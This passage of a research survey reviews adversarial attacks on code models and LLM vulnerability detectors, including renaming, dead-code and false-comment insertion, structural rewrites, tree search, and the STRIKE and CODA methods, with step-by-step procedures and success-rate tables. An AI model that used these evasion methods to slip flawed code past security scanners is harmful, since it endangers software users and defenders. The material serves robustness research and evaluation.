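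Srikant and colleagues therefore let each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ take any value from 0 to 1, and do the same for the choice of token. A site that is 30% changed makes no sense as code, but the model's error now varies continuously with these values, so its gradient shows how to change them to increase the error. After each step, the attack moves the values to the nearest point within the limit. Suppose $k = 1$ and a step gives three sites the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. The correction subtracts 0.25 from each and replaces anything negative with 0, leaving 0.65, 0.35 and 0. At the end, the attack uses these values as probabilities to decide at random whether to change each site.

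The attack works better when it alternates between improving its choice of sites and its choice of tokens, and when it smooths the error by averaging it over ten slightly shifted copies of those choices.

Srikant and colleagues attacked a model that predicts a function's name from its body, using 2,800 Python functions whose names it had predicted perfectly. Their success rate is the percentage of name tokens the model gets wrong after the attack, so it isn't comparable with the rates for classifiers.

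| How the attack chooses | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, random tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random sites, optimized tokens | 19.87 | 37.50 |
| Both optimized, alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 |
| Both optimized, alternating and smoothed | 30.25 | 51.68 |

Most of the effect comes from choosing the right tokens. Choosing the sites as well added three to six points in Python. In Java with five sites, it added only 0.25 points without smoothing, and more with it.

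These figures cover six kinds of change, of which only print statements and dead code are insertions. Without print statements, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 30.25% to 26.46% with one site but hardly changed with five. Training the model on code with placeholders for variable and parameter names made little difference, and the one-site attack still succeeded 31.43% of the time. Training it on the attack's own examples worked better, cutting the rate to 13.75%.

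### When the model returns only a label

Pan and colleagues list this attack as black-box, but it needs the model's gradients. DIP, a 2023 attack that uses only dead code, needs just the predicted label. Yang and colleagues classify DIP as decision-based, whereas many other black-box attacks also use the model's confidence.

If one insertion lowers a detector's confidence in "vulnerable" from 95% to 55% and another has no effect, both return the label "vulnerable". A greedy search like ALERT's can't tell which one to keep. DIP gets around this by doing much of the work away from the target:

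1. It uses a surrogate model to rank the places where an insertion is likely to matter.
2. It borrows snippets from other programs.
3. It makes a snippet inert and inserts it at a highly ranked place.
4. It asks the target for a label, and tries again if the label hasn't changed.

With 20 places and 50 snippets, an attacker has 1,000 single insertions to try. The ranking puts the promising places first if the target is sensitive to the same places as the surrogate, but it doesn't shorten the list.

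An attacker can make a borrowed snippet inert by storing it as text in a variable that nothing uses. The snippet then never runs and doesn't have to be valid code in its new location. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) includes a version of DIP in which a language model inserts the dead code inside a variable. Borrowed code gives the model more varied material than a stock template does, but a reviewer may well wonder why a function stores part of another program as text.

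### False comments do more harm than dead code

Newer experiments on large language models mostly skip the search and measure the effect of ready-made insertions. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. They used 800 synthetic programs from the CRUXEval benchmark and 479 problems based on human-written solutions from a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They ran every altered program to check that it still worked.

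The "garbage code" combines extra global variables, branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. The false comments and print statements contradict the code's behavior in general terms, while each hint is a plausible but wrong claim about how the particular program behaves. The table covers models that answered without reasoning first and shows their average fall in accuracy in percentage points.

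| Insertion | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Wrong hints in comments | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Across both benchmarks, garbage code lowered scores by 6.5 points and false comments lowered them by 13.5. Telling a model to ignore comments barely helped. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on the clean LiveCodeBench programs, 45.7% with false comments, and 45.9% with false comments and the instruction.

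Reasoning step by step helped more. It reduced the average relative loss from 24% to 15% for false comments and from 20% to 6% for wrong hints. Models trained to reason at length did better still on false print statements, losing at most 3.6 points. With wrong hints, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but o3-mini at its high setting lost 28.4. The hints also made the models' reasoning longer, even when the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning on LiveCodeBench grew from 906 to 2,597 tokens.

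The effect also depends on the task. When Lam and colleagues gave the models an output and asked for an input that would produce it, false comments slightly improved the average score. Many inputs can produce the same output, and the comments happened to suggest shortcuts to some of them.

*TREAT* (2025) also found that misleading comments did the most damage of the changes it tested, with a 20.0% drop. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were markedly more robust than models that answer without reasoning. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) likewise found that inserted comments, especially random ones, can make models generate incorrect code.

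The evidence on comments is less settled for vulnerability detection. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes current language models as resilient to adversarial comments, citing a large study from February 2026. *ALIBI* (2026), published a month later, reports that an attacker can still mislead the detector by adapting the comments to it. Both findings can hold if the models are resilient mainly to comments that haven't been adapted in this way.

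A larger model isn't necessarily a more robust detector, either. *SoK* (2025) compared six large language models with UniXcoder, a much smaller model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities. Under attack, GPT-4o's results changed by about 4.4% on average and UniXcoder's by about 6.1%, the second-smallest change of the seven models. Accuracy on clean code was a poor predictor of robustness to attack.

### Agents that can run the code

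Coding agents can search a file and run it, which gives them an advantage over a model that only reads. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agent configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 16 Python security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to recover a secret value from the program. A tool inserted code at random places and checked that each puzzle's original solution still worked. Each row of the table covers 1,040 attempts.

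| Version of the puzzles | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 |
| Comments added | 97.0 |
| Unneeded conditionals added | 95.1 |
| Unused functions added | 94.3 |
| Loops that never run added | 88.5 |
| All four added | 64.0 |
| Identifiers renamed, then all four added | 55.7 |

Adding all four kinds together lowered the score by 34 points, twice the sum of their separate drops (17 points). Extra length doesn't explain this, because the tool added less of each kind when combining them, to keep the program about as long. Renaming alone had lowered the score by less than one point.

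The agents rarely failed because of wrong answers. Across the whole experiment, which also included heavily obfuscated puzzles, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong values. On puzzles with all four insertions, the agents made about twice as many tool calls as on the originals. A higher token limit might therefore let them solve many of the puzzles they failed, though Honarvar and colleagues didn't test one. Exhausting the limit may still be enough for an attacker, since a security scan that runs out of tokens doesn't find the flaw either.

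Comments did no harm here, but this doesn't contradict Lam and colleagues' findings. Honarvar and colleagues call their comments misleading, but the tool drew them from a pool of ordinary programming remarks or made them out of meaningless multilingual text. Lam and colleagues wrote theirs to contradict the code, and their models couldn't run the program to check.

Stronger models largely ignore a single kind of insertion placed at random. Combinations affect them more, and a specific wrong hint could still mislead the reasoning models that resisted false print statements. Neither experiment searched for the insertions that would most harm a particular model's performance. Srikant and colleagues found that random changes had no effect on a model that optimized changes easily defeated, so resistance to random insertions is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

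### Are templates easy to spot?

Pan and colleagues say insertion is easy to automate, and every experiment above supports this. Honarvar and colleagues' tool made 23 altered versions of each puzzle. Duan and colleagues use a language model to write between one and four inert lines that suit the surrounding code.

The main criticism of these attacks is that models easily recognise fixed templates. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) gives the example of CARROT, which uses hand-written patterns such as `if(false)` and `while(false)`. The paper's alternative, as Pan and colleagues describe it, is to mine patterns from syntax trees and greedily insert the one most likely to change the model's answer. Templates can still work, though. Lam and colleagues generated their garbage code from just three, and it lowered the scores of their 17 models by 6.5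 points. A model can probably learn to discount a template it has met in training, but that doesn't mean it will discount one it hasn't seen before.

Inserted code mostly slowed the agents down rather than leading them to wrong conclusions, which is consistent with the criticism that insertion disturbs a model only superficially. That criticism doesn't account for the wrong hints, which changed the answers of some models that were otherwise nearly perfect.

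### What survives a compiler or linter

Compilers remove code that they can prove has no effect. Python's compiler drops a branch under `if False:`, but it keeps the one under `if count < 0:` in the example because it doesn't detect that `count` can only rise. Inserted code survives when the tool can't derive a fact needed to prove it dead. Honarvar and colleagues rely on this by inserting loops whose conditions are always false, for reasons that take careful analysis to see.

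A typical linter, which checks source code for likely mistakes, would warn about the unused `spare` and the discarded `value * 2`, but it cannot detect that the comment is false. It usually only reports problems and leaves the code in place.

None of this matters to a model that receives the source file as submitted. A compiler writes its result to a separate file and leaves the source alone, so even a crude `if False:` reaches the model intact. Survival becomes important only if the defender cleans the code first and gives the model the cleaned version. (It matters for poisoning too, where dead code can serve as a backdoor trigger.)

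*DCE-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to find complex unreachable code that compilers and code editors miss. Comments are easier to remove. Converting a program to its syntax tree and back strips them all, though it leaves false print statements in place. But *ALIBI* advises against removing every comment, because accurate comments help language models find vulnerabilities.

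## Changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour

A defender can replace names with placeholders, strip comments and delete some dead code before a model reads a program. These steps don't undo a structural rewrite, because the program still depends on the rewritten lines. Here is the example function after three such rewrites.

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
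    position = 0
    while position < len(values):
        if limit < values[position]: count = count + 1
        position = position + 1
    return count
```

This version replaces the `for` loop with a `while` loop, swaps the sides of the comparison, and expands `count += 1` to `count = count + 1`. Given the list 3, 8, 12 and the limit 5, the function still returns 2. Given a set instead of a list, the original works but this version crashes, because Python sets can't be indexed. Most structural rewrites similarly preserve behaviour only under certain conditions.

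### Common rewrites and their catches

The examples in the table are in C or C++.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Behaviour changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the loop form | `for (i=0; i<n; i++) f(i);` | `i=0; while (i<n) { f(i); i++; }` | the loop body contains `continue`, which now skips `i++` |
| Invert a condition | `if (a < b) f(); else g();` | `if (a >= b) g(); else f();` | `a` or `b` is NaN |
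| Split a declaration | `int a = 1, b = 2;` | `int a = 1; int b = 2;` | the types differ, as in `int *a, b;`, where only `a` is a pointer |
| Merge a declaration and an assignment | `int a; f(); a = g();` | `int a = g(); f();` | `f` changes something that `g` uses |
| Reorder statements | `a = f(); b = g();` | `b = g(); a = f();` | both functions read from the same file |
| Replace a library call | `cout << x;` | `printf("%f", x);` | `cout` isn't set to six fixed decimals, so 0.5 becomes 0.500000 |
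| Widen a type | `unsigned int x;` | `unsigned long long x;` | the program relies on `x` wrapping round to 0 at its limit |
| Move the increment sign | `i++` | `++i` | the line uses the value, as in `x = i++` |
| Turn `if` into `switch` | `if (c) f(); else g();` | `switch (c) { case 1: f(); break; default: g(); }` | `c` is 2, which counts as true but isn't 1 |

NaN ("not a number") is the result of calculations such as 0.0 divided by 0.0. Any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value is false, so `a < b` and `a >= b` are both false when either value is NaN.

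Published lists of rewrites often leave out such conditions. Pan and colleagues list 16 common rewrites, including `i++` to `++i`, without warning that this one can change behaviour on lines that use the value. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) replaces `a < b` with `!(a > b)`, which is wrong when the two are equal. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of the `if`-to-`switch` rewrite, also adds an empty `case 0` above an existing `case 1`. In C, execution continues from one case into the next unless a `break` stops it, so a program that receives 0 now runs the code meant only for 1.

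### Why proof is so hard

No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. To see why, take any program P and write two more programs. The first returns 0 immediately, and the second runs P, discards its output and then returns 0. These two behave identically exactly when P eventually stops, so a tool that could compare any two programs could also determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

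A tool can still prove particular rewrites safe, as long as it skips the doubtful ones. It might convert a `for` loop only if the body contains no `continue`. Before swapping two statements, it must check that they are independent. This is easy if they use only local numeric variables but hard if they use pointers, because two pointers may point to the same place in memory.

Testing takes less effort, but while it can reveal a difference in behaviour, it can't rule one out. This is a particular problem for vulnerability detection, because many flaws appear only on extreme inputs that ordinary tests don't try. Suppose a program rejects a message if `x + y > z`, where `x` and `y` are the lengths of its two parts and `z` is the space available. If the lengths are 32-bit unsigned integers, the sum of 4,294,967,295 and 1 wraps around to 0, and the oversized message passes the check.

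One of Jung and colleagues' rewrites turns this condition into `(x * 2.0 * 0.5) + y > z * 2.0 * 0.5`. The numbers are now floating-point and don't wrap round, so the program rejects the message. The rewrite repairs the flaw without changing the result of any ordinary test. If the detector correctly classifies the new code as safe, the researchers count this as a successful attack.

### Searching through sequences of rewrites

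Authorship attribution models use coding habits, such as a preference for `while` loops, to identify who wrote a program. Quiring, Maier and Rieck attacked such models in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* with 36 kinds of rewrite, built on the C and C++ compiler Clang. Their attacker can submit any program to the model and see the score it gives each possible author.

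The models turn a program into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs. An attacker who chooses a list that would fool the model usually has no way to find a working program that matches it. Greedy search, which picks the best rewrite at each step, also does badly because a single rewrite often leaves the scores unchanged. Trying every sequence is impractical, since 36 choices at each step give about 60 million sequences of five rewrites.

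Quiring and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The attack becomes a game in which each rewrite is a move. The original program is at the root of a tree, each branch is a rewrite, and each node is the resulting version of the program. The search repeats four steps:

1. It walks down the tree to a version it hasn't examined. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest average score, the fewest visits or the most varied scores, alternating between these rules so that it doesn't neglect unexplored branches.
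2. From there, it generates random sequences of up to five rewrites and submits the program at the end of each sequence to the model.
3. It adds these sequences to the tree.
4. It passes each score back up, so that every version along the way has a record of the scores it led to.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack keeps the rewrite whose branch has the best average and starts again from the new version. The attack stops when the model attributes the code to the wrong author, or when the attack reaches a limit or no longer makes progress.

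Suppose changing a loop has no effect on the scores, but changing the loop and then the output command raises the intended author's score from 10% to 40%. A greedy search would skip the loop change because it brings no immediate gain, while the tree search would include the later 40% score when rating that change.

The experiment used 1,632 C++ programs, averaging 74 lines each, by 204 entrants in the Google Code Jam programming contest. Before the attack, two attribution models identified the right author for 90.4% and 88.4% of the programs. The attack caused both models to misattribute 99% of the programs they had got right, in most cases by adding, removing or changing fewer than five lines.

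Making a model attribute code to a chosen person was harder. It worked 77.3% of the time on one model and 81.3% on the other when the attacker had two samples of that person's code, and 71.2% and 69.1% without them.

Many of these rewrites weren't strictly restructuring. Of those used for impersonation, 38% on one model and 48% on the other changed names, type definitions and included libraries, modelled on the other author's code where the attacker had any. Only 8% and 10% changed control flow, such as by swapping loop forms.

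Quiring and colleagues ran every altered program on the contest's test input, and the output never changed. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove equivalence. One of their rewrites replaces a C++ string, which can grow, with a fixed array of 1,000 characters.

### Copying the habits of another class

Tree search finds which rewrites help by repeatedly querying the model. CODA, the attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, chooses rewrites by looking at programs that the model already puts in a different class.

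CODA starts with the class that the model ranks second most likely for the program under attack. It randomly samples 256 training programs that belong to this class and that the model labels correctly. Ignoring names, it keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack and counts how often they use each form of loop, branch, calculation and constant. For example, if 30 of their 40 loops are `while` loops, CODA turns each `for` loop in the program under attack into a `while` loop with a probability of 75%. It makes 64 versions of the program, keeps the one most similar to those 64 training programs, and then starts renaming variables.

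Tian and colleagues, who developed CODA, describe a C sorting function that CodeBERT identified correctly with 96.5% confidence. CODA changed the function's `for` loops to `while` loops, as used in a reference program that checks for palindromes, and borrowed two of that program's variable names. CodeBERT was then 90.9% confident that the sorting function checked for palindromes. Across five tasks, the full method misled CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on an average of 71% to 74% of the programs they had got right.

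An outsider would struggle to copy CODA exactly, because it needs programs with known labels and takes them from the target's own training set. This requirement is easier to meet for a vulnerability detector, which has only two classes, so any collection of functions that people have marked as safe might do. An attacker with no labels could perhaps submit public code to the target and keep whatever it puts in the desired class. This would take more queries, and Tian and colleagues didn't try it.

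The attack in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) similarly disguises machine-written code, using statistics on coding style from a training set that separates human-written programs from machine-written ones.

### Letting a language model write the variants

Jung and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to rewrite code instead of programming the rewrites. A parser finds the places in a vulnerable function where one of 19 rules applies, and the attack picks a rule at random. The model receives the code and the rule, with instructions to keep all unit tests passing. The parser then checks the syntax of the result. If the detector still flags the function, the attack tries another rewrite, up to four in a row. The attack needs only a yes-or-no answer from the detector.

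Over six detectors and two benchmarks, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time on average, with rates from 14.4% to 81.5%. (The paper gives two different rates for CodeBERT on Devign, 29.2% and 18.9%, and the average fits the lower one.)

The rules evidently matter. When Jung and colleagues just asked a language model to transform the code, the average was 33.9%. Asking it to write equivalent code that would evade a vulnerability detector gave 30.2%, so stating the goal didn't help.

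### What broken variants do to a success rate

Jung and colleagues report that 97.19% of their variants compile and 91.88% pass unit tests. They measured this on 160 C++ solutions to short programming problems because the functions they attacked have no tests.

| Rewrites in a row | Compile (of 160) | Pass tests (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

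The 97.19% is the average of the four compile figures, but the 91.88% covers only two rewrites, and the average for tests is 93.9%. The calculation below uses the reported 91.88%, which would mean that 8.12% of variants are broken.

Let $s$ be the reported success rate and $b$ the share of variants that are broken. If broken variants mislead the detector as often as sound ones do, the rate for working programs is

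$$s(1-b) = 81.5\% \times 0.9188 \approx 74.9\%$$

for the detector that did worst. If every broken variant counted as a success, the rate would be $s - b$, or 73.4%. The correction matters more when the reported rate is low. For the detector with a rate of 14.4%, the same subtraction leaves 6.3%, so more than half of the reported successes could be broken programs.

Even $s - b$ may overestimate the attack's success, because it assumes one variant per function. An attack that keeps trying variants until the detector labels one "safe" tends to select those that have lost their flaw. If 8.12% of variants lose the flaw, an attacker who tries four separate variants of each function will "succeed" against a perfect detector on $1 - 0.9188^4$, or about 29%, of the functions. The real effect is surely smaller, since most broken programs don't become safe ones.

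The tests check only whether each solution still solves its problem, so they also can't show whether a flaw survives. Functions from real projects, with their pointers and links to other files, are probably also easier to break. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini would presumably make fewer mistakes.

### Testing the survey's verdict

Pan and colleagues describe structural changes as varied and well hidden, but also as inefficient, highly random and hard to keep equivalent.

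Code can be restructured in many ways without changing its behaviour. Quiring and colleagues have 36 kinds of rewrite, and CODA has 20 rules. Jung and colleagues also programmed their 19 rules conventionally, and found that the language model's versions varied more in length than the programmed ones, though not in the complexity of their control flow. But a rule is useful only where the program contains the right construct, and a short function may contain few.

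How easy the changes are to spot depends on which ones the attacker allows. Quiring and colleagues, who allowed only plausible changes, gave 15 people six programs each and told them that three of the six had been altered. The participants classified 60% of the programs correctly, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by guessing when there are only 90 judgements. Jung and colleagues' rules produce changes that would be easier for a reviewer to spot, such as wrapping a statement in `if(1)` or multiplying a number by 2.0 and then by 0.5.

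Structural attacks are not necessarily slow. CODA took 197 hours to attack 15 models, whereas ALERT, which only renames identifiers, took 375 hours.

Chance plays a large part in these attacks. The tree search tries random sequences, CODA applies its rules with set probabilities, and AdvCodeGen picks its rules blindly. When Tian and colleagues replaced CODA's guided choice of structural rewrites with a random one, its average success rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. On CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, random rewrites did no better than leaving the structure alone. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) also reports that random edits often fail to evade detection.

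Unguided rewrites can work against an attacker who is trying to hide a flaw. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), behaviour-preserving changes to PrimeVul, a set of vulnerable and safe functions, made a detector catch more of the flaws and raise more false alarms.

### Cheaper to write, dearer to check

Quiring and colleagues had to program each of their rewrites, using tools to trace where every value comes from and which declaration every name refers to. A language model can make such rewrites from little more than a description of the rule. But once someone has shown that a hand-written rule preserves behaviour under certain conditions, it will do so in every program that meets them. A language model may apply the same rule correctly in one program and wrongly in the next, so each variant has to be checked separately.

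Dipongkor and colleagues used 28 prompts to have GPT-4o rewrite solutions from LeetCode, a site that tests programs automatically. They collected the LeetCode programs partly because earlier authorship datasets came without tests. They submitted the variants to LeetCode to check that they still worked, and wrote a parser to check that GPT-4o had made the requested change, because it sometimes hadn't. The variants that passed both checks misled an older authorship attribution model 42.2% of the time, and six of the seven language models they tested were harder to mislead.

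Without tests, people have to read the code to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. *NatGVD* (2025) compiled every file its attack altered and compared 100 of them with the originals by hand. It found no change in behaviour in those 100, but the error rate across all the altered files could still be about 3%.

Language models have therefore shifted much of the work from rewriting code to checking the rewritten versions, and this work grows with the number of variants. This is a bigger problem for researchers than for attackers. An attacker who wants to get a single flawed function past a scanner can check by hand that the flaw still works, but a researcher who reports a success rate over hundreds of functions has to check them all.

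## How the three input changes compare on the same models, and how they are caught

Success rates from separate papers can't show whether renaming, insertion or restructuring works best, because each paper chose its own models, programs and search limits. A fair comparison has to test all three on the same models. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, found that renaming was the most studied, appearing in 86.5% of the studies it reviewed, compared with 64.5% for dead code and 58% for control-flow changes.

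### STRIKE, an attack that uses all three

STRIKE, which Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, makes its changes in a fixed order and stops as soon as the model errs:

1. A language model inserts dead code.
2. It rewrites loops and branches in another form.
3. It reorders statements that don't depend on each other.
4. A separate search, without the language model, renames identifiers.

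In the first three stages, a parser cuts the program into blocks and the language model writes ten versions of each. STRIKE discards versions with syntax errors and keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to the original's. It tests three altered programs at a time, builds on the best one, and narrows the search after two rounds without progress. In the last stage, it tries 30 candidates for every name it hasn't yet changed. It keeps the best renaming even if it doesn't help, but stops after two unhelpful renamings in a row.

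Duan and colleagues compared STRIKE with four earlier attacks. ALERT, BeamAttack and ITGen only rename identifiers, while CODA also restructures code. Some attacks can't run on every task. For example, CODA needs class labels, which summaries don't have. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
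|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 35.5 | 98.5 | 73.5 |
| CODA | 24.6 | 93.3 | – |
| ITGen | 20.7 | – | – |
| ALERT | 17.9 | 61.1 | 48.4 |
| BeamAttack | 14.2 | – | 37.3 |

The vulnerability column makes every attack look stronger than it is, because the models got only about 64% of those functions right beforehand. Suppose a detector always labels 28% of the functions correctly and labels the rest at random. It would get half of the other 72% right by chance, for a total of 64%. More than half of its correct answers (36 out of every 64) would then be due to chance, but an attack that overturned one of them would still count as a success. Real detectors don't divide so neatly, but many of their correct answers are probably just as easy to overturn.

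ALERT did far worse against accurate detectors. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues used a version of CodeBERT that classified 98.7% of its test functions correctly, and ALERT misled it 4.2% of the time. In the STRIKE experiments, ALERT misled CodeBERT 50.5% of the time. One study used Java functions and the other used C, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. Clone detection, where the models were about 96% accurate, is a better guide to STRIKE's advantage over CODA, which was 11 points on that task.

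The targets are also small, older models. Duan and colleagues tried two newer ones, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but only on vulnerability detection. The Qwen model classified 61.9% of the functions correctly, and STRIKE then misled it on 99.96% of those. Because the model's accuracy was low before the attack, the result is weak evidence of how STRIKE would perform against models that are good at the task.

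Against CodeBERT, STRIKE made an average of 906 queries per program for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarization. It also made about four or five requests to the language model. The running times were reported without a unit as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.14. Minutes seem most likely, since 1,505 queries in a third of a second would be implausible. ITGen and CODA used fewer resources than STRIKE on clone detection, and ALERT used fewer on vulnerability detection, while STRIKE used the fewest on summarization.

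The choice of language model also affects query count and success rate. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, the attack on CodeGPT for vulnerability detection needed 332 queries instead of 1,409, but its success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

### Which stage does the work

Duan and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by removing stages and rerunning the attack. These are average success rates, in percent, over the three tasks.

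| Version of STRIKE | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Without dead code | 67.0 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| Without rewritten loops and branches | 69.8 | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Without reordering | 71.4 | 60.6 | 57.3 |
| Renaming only | 63.0 | 53.2 | 48.4 |
| Everything except renaming | 28.9 | 29.3 | 37.5 |

Renaming alone did better than the other three changes together on every model. Part of its lead may come from a more thorough search. With five names to change, the renaming stage tests up to 150 candidates before its first choice, while the other stages test three altered programs at a time. The results therefore show that renaming contributes most to STRIKE, but they don't show that models are more sensitive to names than to structure.

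Renaming was also the safest change. In automatic checks of the code, 99.6% of renamings passed, compared with 98.7% of dead-code insertions, 97.9% of reorderings and 92.6% of rewritten loops and branches. The checks were inconclusive for most of the rewrites that didn't pass.

For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also ran about 88% of the eligible programs. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the altered versions behaved like the originals. When only those versions were counted, the success rates fell by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. This test works only if the functions come from the Juliet suite, which is in doubt.

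### Other studies rank the changes differently

In 2023, Du, Wen and colleagues compared five attacks on three small models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. Four of the attacks, MHM, ALERT, WIR-Random and ACCENT, rename identifiers. MHM and WIR-Random draw the new names at random, while ACCENT picks names with similar embeddings. The fifth attack, StyleTransfer, generates up to 500 random variants of a program with dead code, log statements, swapped loops and similar edits. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the three models.

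| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6 | 37.3 | 90.6 | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6 | 17.8 | 64.9 | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 32.3 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 10.1 | 8.8 | 42.2 | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 446 | 14.7 |

Renaming works best overall, but StyleTransfer beat ALERT on vulnerability detection against all three models. StyleTransfer almost never worked on clone detection. Du, Wen and colleagues suggest that clone detectors learn to ignore such edits because their training data already contains pairs of programs that differ in these ways. For summarization, changing only the names of the function and its parameters was enough in 61% to 89% of MHM's attempts, depending on the setting.

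Even the ranking of two renaming attacks can change between studies. Du, Wen and colleagues, who designed BeamAttack, found that it beat ALERT with fewer queries. Duan and colleagues later found that it did worse than ALERT on both tasks where they compared them.

Some newer tests also find renaming the most harmful change. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) measured how often program-repair models find a working fix within ten attempts. Renaming local variables cut this rate by between 50.5% and 57.3%. Swapping loop forms did moderate harm, while adding log statements or renaming parameters did little. Renaming parameters even slightly improved two models' results, so the harm depends on which names the attacker changes. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, five of six models were more robust to changes to whole statements than to changes to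 words, such as renamed variables.

Other tests gave different results. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs output. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 76.4% after renaming, and by the same amount after other behaviour-preserving changes. Gemini-3-Pro matched it on the original programs, but its accuracy fell less. In *TREAT*, misleading comments did the most damage. The agents that Honarvar and colleagues tested handled renaming far better than loops that never run.

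### The same string in five places

Sun, Oprea and Wong compared several changes more directly in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They put a specially chosen string into vulnerable C and C++ functions in one of five places: a variable's name, a comment, the name of an unused macro, a block that an `#ifdef` line tells the compiler to skip, or a branch that never runs. To find a string $\sigma$ for each place, they used the gradients of a surrogate, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to raise the score

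$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[\log p(\text{benign}\mid x_i,\sigma)-\log p(\text{vulnerable}\mid x_i,\sigma)\Big]$$

over ten vulnerable functions $x_i$. The score is positive when the model, on average, leans towards "benign". The attacker does this once and then reuses the string on other functions and other detectors. The table shows how many of 5,000 flawed functions each detector caught at first, and how many of those the string then hid, both in percent.

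| Detector | Caught at first | Name | Comment | `#ifdef` | Macro | Dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 26.9 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 59.8 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 4.7 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 31.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 17.6 |

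Here renaming came last or second to last on every detector. An attacker who tried all five places would hide 87.0% of the flaws GPT-4o had caught and 44.0% of those GPT-5-mini had caught.

The ranking changes when the attacker can use the target's own gradients. With them, renaming's success rate against CodeAstra rose from 4.7% to 85.4%, while the `#ifdef` block's fell from 42.6% to 16.6%. Sun and colleagues think the search for a good `#ifdef` string got stuck. A low success rate can therefore mean the search failed, rather than that the model is robust to that kind of change.

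Some of these detectors were poor to begin with. CodeAstra flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions but also 70% of the harmless ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. GPT-5-mini flagged 74% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the harmless ones.

The most effective kind of change depends on the model and the task. Names matter most to small models and to tasks such as summarization, where a name often reveals the answer. Inserted text can do more harm to large language models, particularly when the attacker has optimized it.

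### Attacks built on one model and used on another

In 2019, *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* found no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models, even models trained on the same data. In 2021, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* tested renamed programs built for one summarization model on four others, and found that ACCENT's examples transferred better than those from an MHM-style search.

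Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, tested whether an attack built on a small model also works on large ones. They used the attack of Srikant and colleagues, which mixes renaming and insertion, on a model with 48 million parameters. They then gave the altered programs to five large language models, which had to pick each function's name from a list of 500. Of the functions each model had named correctly before the attack, GPT-4 misnamed 21.0%, Claude-2 23.0%, Claude-Instant-1 25.1% and GPT-3.5 29.5%. CodeLlama misnamed 53.3%, but it had named only 9% of the functions correctly to begin with. The small model itself erred on 44.8%.

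Zhang and colleagues didn't report how random edits of the same size affected the large models, so some of the errors may come from the clutter itself rather than from anything the attack learned on the small model.

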